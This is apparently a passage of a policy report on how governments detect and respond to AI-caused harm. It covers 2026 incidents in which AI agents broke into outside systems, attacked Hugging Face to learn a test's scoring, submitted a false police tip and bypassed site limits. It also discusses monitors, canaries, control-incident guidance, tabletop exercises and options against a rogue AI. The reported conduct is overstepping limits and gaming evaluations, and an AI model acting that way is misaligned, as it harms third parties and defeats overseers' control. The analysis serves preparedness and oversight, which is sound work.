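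The results surprised people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of experts and skilled forecasters taken before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Participants who had AI thought it less helpful at the end than at the start, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

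With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

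Newer models might help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the records and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that required no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. These findings weaken the view that lack of practical experience was the only obstacle, but they don't show that novices using newer models would succeed in the laboratory. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

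The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That is compatible with the trial, in which a few novices succeeded with AI and a few without it. Showing that AI helped would require knowing how many comparable novices succeeded without it.

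AI companies use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, says that the model reached CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, at which AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for biological and chemical capabilities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). That level, like CB-1, concerns help for people without expert training.

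These findings contradict the trial less than they seem to. They concern models released more than a year later, and they are judgments made for safety purposes, so a company may apply a threshold before anyone has proved that the danger is real. The judgments are also open to argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model did not reach CB-2, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have counted. In the company's exercise with expert teams, no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

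Experts may be a more serious concern than novices. In September Anthropic said it had blocked accounts whose biological research could have supported weapons development. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists, and that the company could not tell whether they meant harm. We can learn little from the novice trial about how much AI would help such scientists.

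The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. It also found that an early version of the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

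## How authorities find out that something has gone wrong

When an AI system does harm, a government may first hear of it from the company that runs the system, and in 2026 companies sometimes took months to report it. There may be nobody counting the cases, as doctors had done with COVID-19 patients for more than two months before the World Health Organization called the disease a pandemic.

Outside authorities usually step in only after someone notices that something is wrong, someone works out that an AI system caused it, someone tells a public body, and officials decide that it is an emergency. If each step waits for the one before, the delays add up. In the invented city, residents would notice dry taps within minutes. Engineers might then spend hours ruling out a broken cable or a foreign attack before they suspected the supplier's update, and the supplier might consult its lawyers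 before it told the government.

Officials can sometimes respond before they know the cause of a failure. They can send water tankers to a city that has run dry, for example, but they need to know that an update caused the shortage before they can tell other cities to refuse that update.

People notice severe harm sooner than mild harm, but they may take just as long to explain it. Everyone in Spain noticed the 2025 blackout at once, but the expert panel didn't publish its final report on the causes until the following year. Because a collapse would be just as obvious, the slow discoveries of 2026 are less relevant to how quickly people would notice one than to how long a problem might go undetected before anything visibly breaks. During that time, an agent might already be inside a utility's network, and engineers could still remove it easily.

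### How long it took in 2026

In each of these incidents, AI agents acted on outside systems in ways nobody had authorised. The figures in brackets are times measured from the start of each incident.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic's Claude models break into three organisations | Late July (three to four months) | Unclear | 30 July |
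| May: Google's Gemini breaches three companies | Unclear | Unclear | September (about four months) |
| 18 June: an OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear | 10 September (84 days) | By October |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Attack known by 16 July (5 days), cause found 20 July (9 days) | Unclear | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| 18 July: a Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |

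The reported delays for Google and for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

Hugging Face's case came to light the fastest, and the victim raised the alarm. But victims can't be relied on to do this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and got into real systems. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July.

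Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs, which helps to explain why nobody had seen them. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms alongside the three real ones.

Recognising AI as the cause can be harder than noticing the harm. Hugging Face disclosed an attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In Philadelphia, the tip looked like a message from a witness, and only Anthropic's records showed otherwise. Ordinary security monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a summary of a workshop by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology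 (NIST). Investigators also struggle to reproduce what happened, because an AI system may behave differently when given the same task again.

Evidence disappears in the meantime. Many organisations keep security logs for only about 90 days, TechRadar notes. An Australian investigator who started work on 10 September would have had six days before a system with a 90-day limit deleted the entries for 18 June.

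Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police nine days after it discovered the tip. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese account, dates the notice to 8 October, a day later than the police do, and says that Anthropic finished its technical checks first. Checking before reporting is reasonable when a false alarm could misdirect police or engineers, but most of the delay came earlier, while nobody at the company knew about the tip. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

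OpenAI's announcement in July led a competitor to search its own records, which a confidential report to a government might not have done. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. A government that received every report but passed none on would learn about individual incidents but wouldn't help anyone find the next one.

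### How far the agents got, and who stopped them

The attack on Hugging Face involved the most agents. METR, which published an investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI traced it to the agents and then moved to contain them.

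A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ended up on 15 outside systems. Neither Anthropic nor two of the three victims noticed the break-ins, so most of them probably ended when the test runs did. Anthropic then paused some training and tightened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor with an AI-written summary.

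While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. It reported an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached an investigator. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

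Anthropic published that case on 9 October, along with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one of the others, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, so the model using it found a flaw in a script on the same server and used that to run the calculation there. In another, a practice copy of a government form failed to load, so the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of these cases as persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says they did minimal harm. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and cut off live internet access for all its internal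 evaluations.

The true number of such incidents is uncertain. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author's tally is above 80, but the author's company, Mitiga, sells protection against such incidents, and the article does not list the incidents in that tally.

Agents can cross organisational and national borders without anyone telling them to. An American company's agent got into an Australian government portal, and the company told the Australian government nearly three months later. But no society lost power, water or hospitals in any of these incidents. On the scale used here, they were local disruptions or too mild to count as disruptions.

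The official response was correspondingly modest. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Philadelphia demanded stronger safeguards and began to consider new regulations, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the same breach, and OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The most detailed federal response was a set of voluntary practices for AI companies.

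### Why small incidents say little about large ones

Thirty contained incidents don't show that the next one will also stay small. Even if the incidents were independent and all of the same kind, 30 without a collapse would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of almost 10 per cent that the next one causes a collapse. After 80 such incidents, the chance could still be just under 4 per cent, which is very high for an event that bad. The true chance may be far lower, but counting small incidents can't establish that.

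A larger incident might also leave responders unable to work, which none of these incidents did. OpenAI's engineers could trace the attack on Hugging Face because their own computers, phones and records still worked.

The agents also had little reason to keep going, because most were trying to finish a test and their activity mattered less once it was over. None is known to have tried to survive a shutdown for weeks or to sabotage the people looking for it. The damage also did not grow while nobody was watching. Australia could tolerate an 84-day wait to hear about a breach because the breach stayed the same size. Harm that doubled every five days would have grown more than 100,000-fold in that time.

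Finally, the record includes only incidents that somebody found. The companies discovered many of them by searching their own logs, and outsiders can't easily check what the searches missed. The 2026 cases do support the narrower conclusion that most unauthorised actions found so far did little damage.

### What the American agencies recommend

On 16 October, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response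 Practices* explains.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If an engineer closed an unguarded route to the internet just before an agent would have used it, that would probably be a near-miss.

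The attack on Hugging Face easily fits the definition of a control incident. The false murder tip is a harder case, because no explicit rule prohibited submitting forms. It probably still counts, because the definition includes implicit policies and any sensible operator would have forbidden inventing evidence for the police.

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for instance if an agent moves machinery or money without permission.

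The definition leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked. If a criminal hid instructions on a web page and an agent obeyed them by shutting down a water plant, that would count as a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, who have to fix different things in each case. But people would lose their water either way, so a government that tracked only control incidents would miss some of the ways AI could cause a collapse.

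Several of the ten practices would shorten the delay before anyone notices a problem. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. According to National Law Review's summary, the practices include monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They also include planting "canaries", traps that reveal an agent has left its permitted area, and testing the monitors, because an agent's output may contain an attack on the program that reads it.

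Companies should keep copies of the model and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that authorities can establish the cause. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to give the human check more weight.

Before restarting an agent, a company should show that its improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it, for instance, may teach it to evade the monitor.

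Under the reporting practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should first notify the victims, including third parties whose systems an agent only passed through. They should then meet any legal duty to report, and after that voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

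These practices do less to help officials decide whether an event is an emergency. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could rate the same event very differently.

TechRadar objects that the guidance is written for AI companies, while the organisations hit in these incidents were not training or testing agents. The article recommends that every organisation keep its own logs of what agents do on its systems and check any account an agent gives of its own actions. That would have helped the two victims that noticed nothing. National Law Review expects the practices to become the standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so they may have some force even though they are voluntary.

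Faster detection would not always leave people time to decide what to do. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agencies therefore recommend shutting down the affected activity automatically. But Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that operators who can't tell how far a problem extends could suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If a power company depended on such a system, stopping it could cause the outage that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

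### What companies have to report

Some reporting duties are already law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most of the incidents in the table probably did not qualify. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

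US federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents, but the main federal reporting rule for private companies is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA sent its final rule under the act to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still going on in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

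The rule would apply to most companies other than small businesses in 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and information technology. They would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. An AI fault that stopped a power company's computers without an intrusion might fall outside the rule, because the rule covers incidents that jeopardise systems "without lawful authority". Congress is also considering a bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

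A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem does little to speed up the discovery. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the false tip, Anthropic would have had to tell the police by 1 October, which would have cut the total delay from 81 days to 75. Such a deadline may also discourage a company from searching its old logs, since it would have to report whatever it found. A requirement to search regularly would probably save more time than a shorter deadline.

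Reports between governments have the same limitation. In September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, but each government can use it to share only what it already knows.

### Warning signs before an emergency

Officials could also watch for signs of trouble before an incident becomes serious. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven behaviours to monitor:

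- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators;
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or hiding errors;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access rights or outside help;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation;
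- drift, in which a system's good behaviour gradually degrades in use.

All seven behaviours have appeared in experiments or in real products, so a single sighting is little cause for alarm. The warning level depends on where they appear and how often. At level 0 nobody has observed any of them, and at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people use, and level 3 means several such incidents with a consistent pattern. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more of the behaviours in a single case. At level 5 corrective measures no longer work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

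The summer's incidents are hard to place on this scale, which works only if tests stay separate from real use. Most happened during tests, which suggests level 1, but the tests reached real companies and government websites. Some incidents did measurable harm, which is a sign of level 4.

An accurate warning level also depends on prompt reporting. An official who set the level on 10 July 2026, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, would not have known about the break-ins by Claude that began in April, the Gemini breaches in May or the Medicare breach in June.

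## What a national government could do

A warning helps only if the national government can act on it. Suppose it learns within an hour that a supplier's update is shutting down the invented city's water and power. To protect other cities, ministers must be willing to order every utility to disconnect the supplier's system, even where it still seems to work. They need a law that lets them give the order, and someone has to know which utilities use the system and how to run the pumps without it. The order must also reach those utilities before the update does.

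A government needs willingness, legal authority, technical means and speed, and if it lacks one, the other three are of little use. If it had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, and the chances were independent, it would have a 24 per cent chance of meeting all four. In practice the requirements affect each other. A minister who doubts that an order is legal will wait for advice, and one who knows that the hospitals have working generators will be more willing to cut the power.

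No government has had to respond to a societal collapse caused by AI, so the evidence comes from tabletop exercises, plans, and laws passed for other emergencies.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend to the president how to respond. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were when the exercise was run.

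In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, officials have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

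Current or former government officials, including seven who had held top posts, filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. All 11 participants in the fourth run had government experience, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

The participants' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

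A wrong guess could therefore do more harm than a delay. If officials thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible and a 40 per cent chance that AI was, acting against China would carry a 40 per cent risk of wrongly antagonising the country whose help they most needed. Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

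The other big problem was technical. In all four runs, participants questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They would have preferred to switch off only the riskiest ones, but they did not know which those were. Lacking anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries and does not identify individual machines. The government would also need help from the private companies that own most of the machines and the foreign manufacturers that make many of them.

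Some participants suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an intruder who controlled a machine's software could block a shutdown order. In two runs, others raised security and civil rights concerns. Anyone who gained control of a switch that stopped every connected car could do a lot of damage. Participants in one run also pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks that officials needed to organise a response.

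### The European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises based on a less extreme scenario. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

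The government was reluctant to act against the developer from the start, because doing so would mean admitting a failure and damaging a company it considered a strategic asset. Officials had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of how dangerous it was. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on what would count as one.

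In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so anyone could download and run it. A government can order a company to stop offering a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have already saved. The officials lost the leverage they had in the first turn, and protecting the likely targets became more important. They could not do this efficiently because national agencies had no overall assessment of which systems were most exposed.

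### How much the exercises show

Exercises like these are good at finding gaps in a plan, though they can't prove that it would work. If a dozen well-informed people want to disconnect the most vulnerable power stations and none of them knows where to find a list of those stations, it may well not exist.

The gaps that participants identified also need checking, because someone at an energy regulator or a utility may have the list they were missing. Officials and analysts in four countries raised many of the same issues, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all seven sessions used the same RAND method and the researchers chose the scenarios.

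The exercises probably made some things too easy. The researchers had written the Robot Insurgency story in advance, so the agents could not adapt to what the participants decided. In the second turn, participants learned the cause for certain, whereas real officials might still have been arguing about it. Nobody had to sign an order that would leave a city without power or explain it to voters afterwards. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to explore a poorly understood problem, and they plan further runs in which participants have better tools or ready-made plans to criticise. A drill in which a water company disconnected its AI system for a day would be better evidence about technical means, because it would show whether the company could still supply water.

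### What the law allows

Most emergency laws are older than the AI systems they might have to deal with, and some apply only to emergencies with particular causes.

An American president has no general power to do whatever an emergency requires. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than a hundred specific powers that Congress has granted. Under the Communications Act, for example, the president can close wired communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, and it is unclear how far this power covers the internet. The energy secretary can issue orders to protect the power grid once the president has declared a "grid security emergency", which the law defines mainly in terms of deliberate attacks and solar storms.

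A faulty AI update might not satisfy either law, because it is neither a war nor a deliberate attack. A Chinese cyberattack could satisfy both, but lawyers would dispute whether an attack by AI agents that nobody controlled does. Other powers might apply in these cases. For example, the energy secretary can also order power plants to run during a shortage. But officials would have to find the right law while the failure was spreading, perhaps before they knew its cause.

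Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 avoids most of this problem because it defines an emergency by its effects. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting supplies of water, energy or money. Ministers can then make temporary regulations that do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do, if existing law is not enough and the regulations are proportionate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. No British government has used these powers, even for COVID-19, so nobody knows how well they would work.

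The European Union has no emergency government. Its member states are responsible for their own security and have their own emergency laws. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers might help against a dangerous model over weeks or months, but they give the Commission no control over data centres or power lines.

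Chinese authorities face fewer legal obstacles. The Cybersecurity Law allows them to restrict communications in part of the country with the approval of the State Council, China's central government. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, years before the law existed, they cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

Xinjiang also shows why some people want governments to have less emergency power. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long argued that American presidents can declare emergencies too easily and extend them for too long. Congress can end an emergency by passing a law, but the president can veto it, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The Cato scholars want emergencies to expire unless Congress votes to continue them.

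This would slow the response very little, because a president could still act in the first hour and Congress would vote days or weeks later, when it knew more about the cause. Needing a vote would be more of an obstacle if the government had to keep networks switched off for months because a dangerous system might still be running on them undetected. But a vote also matters most for a measure that drastic.

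### The American plan for a "black" cyber incident

Legal powers don't specify each official's role. In a November 2026 Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews described how the American government would organise its response to the worst kind of cyberattack. Officials grade incidents from level 0, white, to level 5, black. A black incident poses an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

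CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), a proposed revision of a 2016 plan, assigns CISA to help victims protect their systems. The Department of Justice and the FBI lead the pursuit of the attackers, and the intelligence agencies gather information about them. If an incident's severity is rated level 3 or above, a joint group may coordinate the agencies' work.

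The draft plan assigns roles but creates no new powers. CISA describes it as a flexible framework rather than step-by-step instructions, and it is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. The government usually leaves a private company to manage its own recovery from an incident. The plan deals only with computers, so a city that lost its water supply would get water tankers under separate arrangements.

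The plan could cover an AI fault, because its definition of a cyber incident includes any event on a network that endangers computer-controlled infrastructure, whether or not anyone intended it. But much of the work it describes depends on there being an attacker the FBI can identify and prosecute, and in the second turn of the Robot Insurgency exercise there was nobody to arrest.

### Automatic and authorised responses

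Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically when something crosses a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation through increasingly severe steps. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government than the last, and officials keep it in place until they verify that it is safe to lift.

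He also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much of society's infrastructure the response would restrict:

| Class | What the response restricts | Automatic measures for accidents | Authorised steps against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Kill switches, limits on how fast agents can act, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
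| 1 | Networks, data centres or robots on a larger scale | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a joint international response |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure in general, including power and factories | Shutdowns in several countries at once | The same infrastructure, with catastrophic side effects accepted to prevent something worse |

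Class 0 requires little from the government. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop it without a court order, as Anthropic did on a smaller scale when it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Gruetzemacher expects that few incidents would require shutting down just two or three data centres. An incident that had spread beyond one data centre would probably have spread much further. Officials might therefore have to go almost directly from a small response to a very large one.

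Automatic measures act quickly enough, but they make false alarms more harmful. A national circuit breaker that checked for danger every minute would make more than half a million checks a year. If one check in a million gave a false alarm, it would shut something down by mistake about once every two years. This is why Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2.

He also wants the system to be disconnected if its circuit breaker is damaged or hacked. This makes sense for an AI trading program, where disconnection costs money, but less sense for an AI that runs a water supply. Anyone who wanted to stop the water would only need to break the circuit breaker. The design is safe only if people or simpler software can take over the pumps and keep them running when the AI is disconnected.

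The authorised steps may be too slow. Gruetzemacher says that a Class 2 shutdown requires approval from the top of government and very high confidence that the threat is real, which he admits officials may not be able to get quickly. He suggests that infrastructure operators might need standing instructions to shut their systems down if communications fail, unless they are told otherwise. These instructions would still work if an AI had cut off the government's communications, but an ordinary phone outage could also trigger them.

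Governments would also have to know which kind of loss of control they faced before they could choose between the two approaches. Participants in the RAND exercises were divided over much the same problem. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to tell an accident from an adversary.

### The most extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might in theory use alone, at short notice and worldwide. The paper assumes a worst case in which an AI has spread around the globe, can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent threat to people in general, though no such system exists.

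The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds the pulse's effect on computers highly uncertain, because ordinary buildings provide some protection and data centres may provide more. He estimates that reaching even a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 explosions. The damage to power grids could cripple people's ability to fight back while an AI with protected equipment kept operating. Other nuclear powers could not distinguish the operation from the start of a nuclear war unless the United States had convinced them of its purpose beforehand, and they might respond with their own weapons.

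Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but it would still disrupt services that people need to live. A complete shutdown would also be very hard, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner. The third option is to release another AI, either to hunt down the rogue system or to compete with it for computing power. This could be better targeted than the other two options, but nobody has shown that it would work, and people might lose control of the second AI as well.

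Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on preventing such a situation and planning for it together. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His conclusion therefore applies to a rogue AI that has already spread everywhere, and may not hold for one that authorities could still isolate in a few buildings.

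### When the response spreads the harm

A government's response can turn a local disruption into a global one. A data centre in one country may run payroll systems, hospital records and shipping software for customers in fifty others, who would all lose service if the authorities closed it. The closure might be lawful and seem sensible to the government, since most of the people it harmed would live elsewhere.

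The formula from earlier sections shows when a shutdown makes things worse. Suppose each AI failure causes an average of 0.95 more, so that a single failure leads to about 20 in total. Cutting the networks lowers the average to 0.5 but causes 50 new failures. The total is then 51 / (1 − 0.5), or 102, about five times as many as if the government had done nothing. But if the average had been 1.05, the failures would have had no limit, and the same shutdown would have been well worth it. Officials would have to decide without knowing whether the average was 0.95 or 1.05.

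Less drastic measures can also do harm. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Newsweek that organisations must now choose between installing security fixes at machine speed, which may break essential systems, and waiting while attackers use AI to exploit the weaknesses. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, blamed hurried updates for many of the recent outages. If a government ordered every utility to install an emergency fix the same night, many systems could fail at once for the same reason, as they did after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

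Blaming the wrong country could do even more damage. In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency exercise, the United States had suffered 26 deaths in Los Angeles and widespread disruption. A military confrontation with China over the attack could have killed far more people, in countries that the attack had hardly touched. Panic is another danger. In two of the runs, participants discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

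Gruetzemacher argues that a severe response should do about as much damage as the incident that triggers it. Ideally, he would set a level of damage for each class and allow the response once the damage passed that level. But the decision should depend on how much harm the response could still prevent, not on how much has already happened. If the failures are about to stop by themselves, a shutdown only adds to the damage. If the damage is doubling every day, waiting for it to reach the set level wastes the days when a small response might have been enough.

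Backup supplies could justify ordering a shutdown even when the threat is less likely to be real. Suppose a shutdown would cost $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the threat were real. It would be worth ordering if the chance of a real threat were above 10 per cent. If stocks of food, generators and manual controls reduced the cost to $20 billion, that threshold would fall to 2 per cent. If the shutdown had only an even chance of working, the thresholds would double to 20 and 4 per cent.

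Gruetzemacher wants society to prepare for the effects of its own emergency measures, mainly because leaders who expect a shutdown to cause a famine will probably hesitate until it is too late. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Food stocks would also be useful in a flood or a war. But they could make a leader too willing to order a shutdown on weak evidence, which is a reason to also limit how long emergency powers last.

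### Removing the threat before restoring services

Once a shutdown has stopped the harm, each further day offline would cost money and perhaps lead to deaths, so the authorities would face strong pressure to restore the networks. But they would first have to remove the cause of the harm, a step that Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. A contained AI system could have left copies of itself on ordinary people's devices that could restart when the networks came back, and it would by then have learned from its first attempt.

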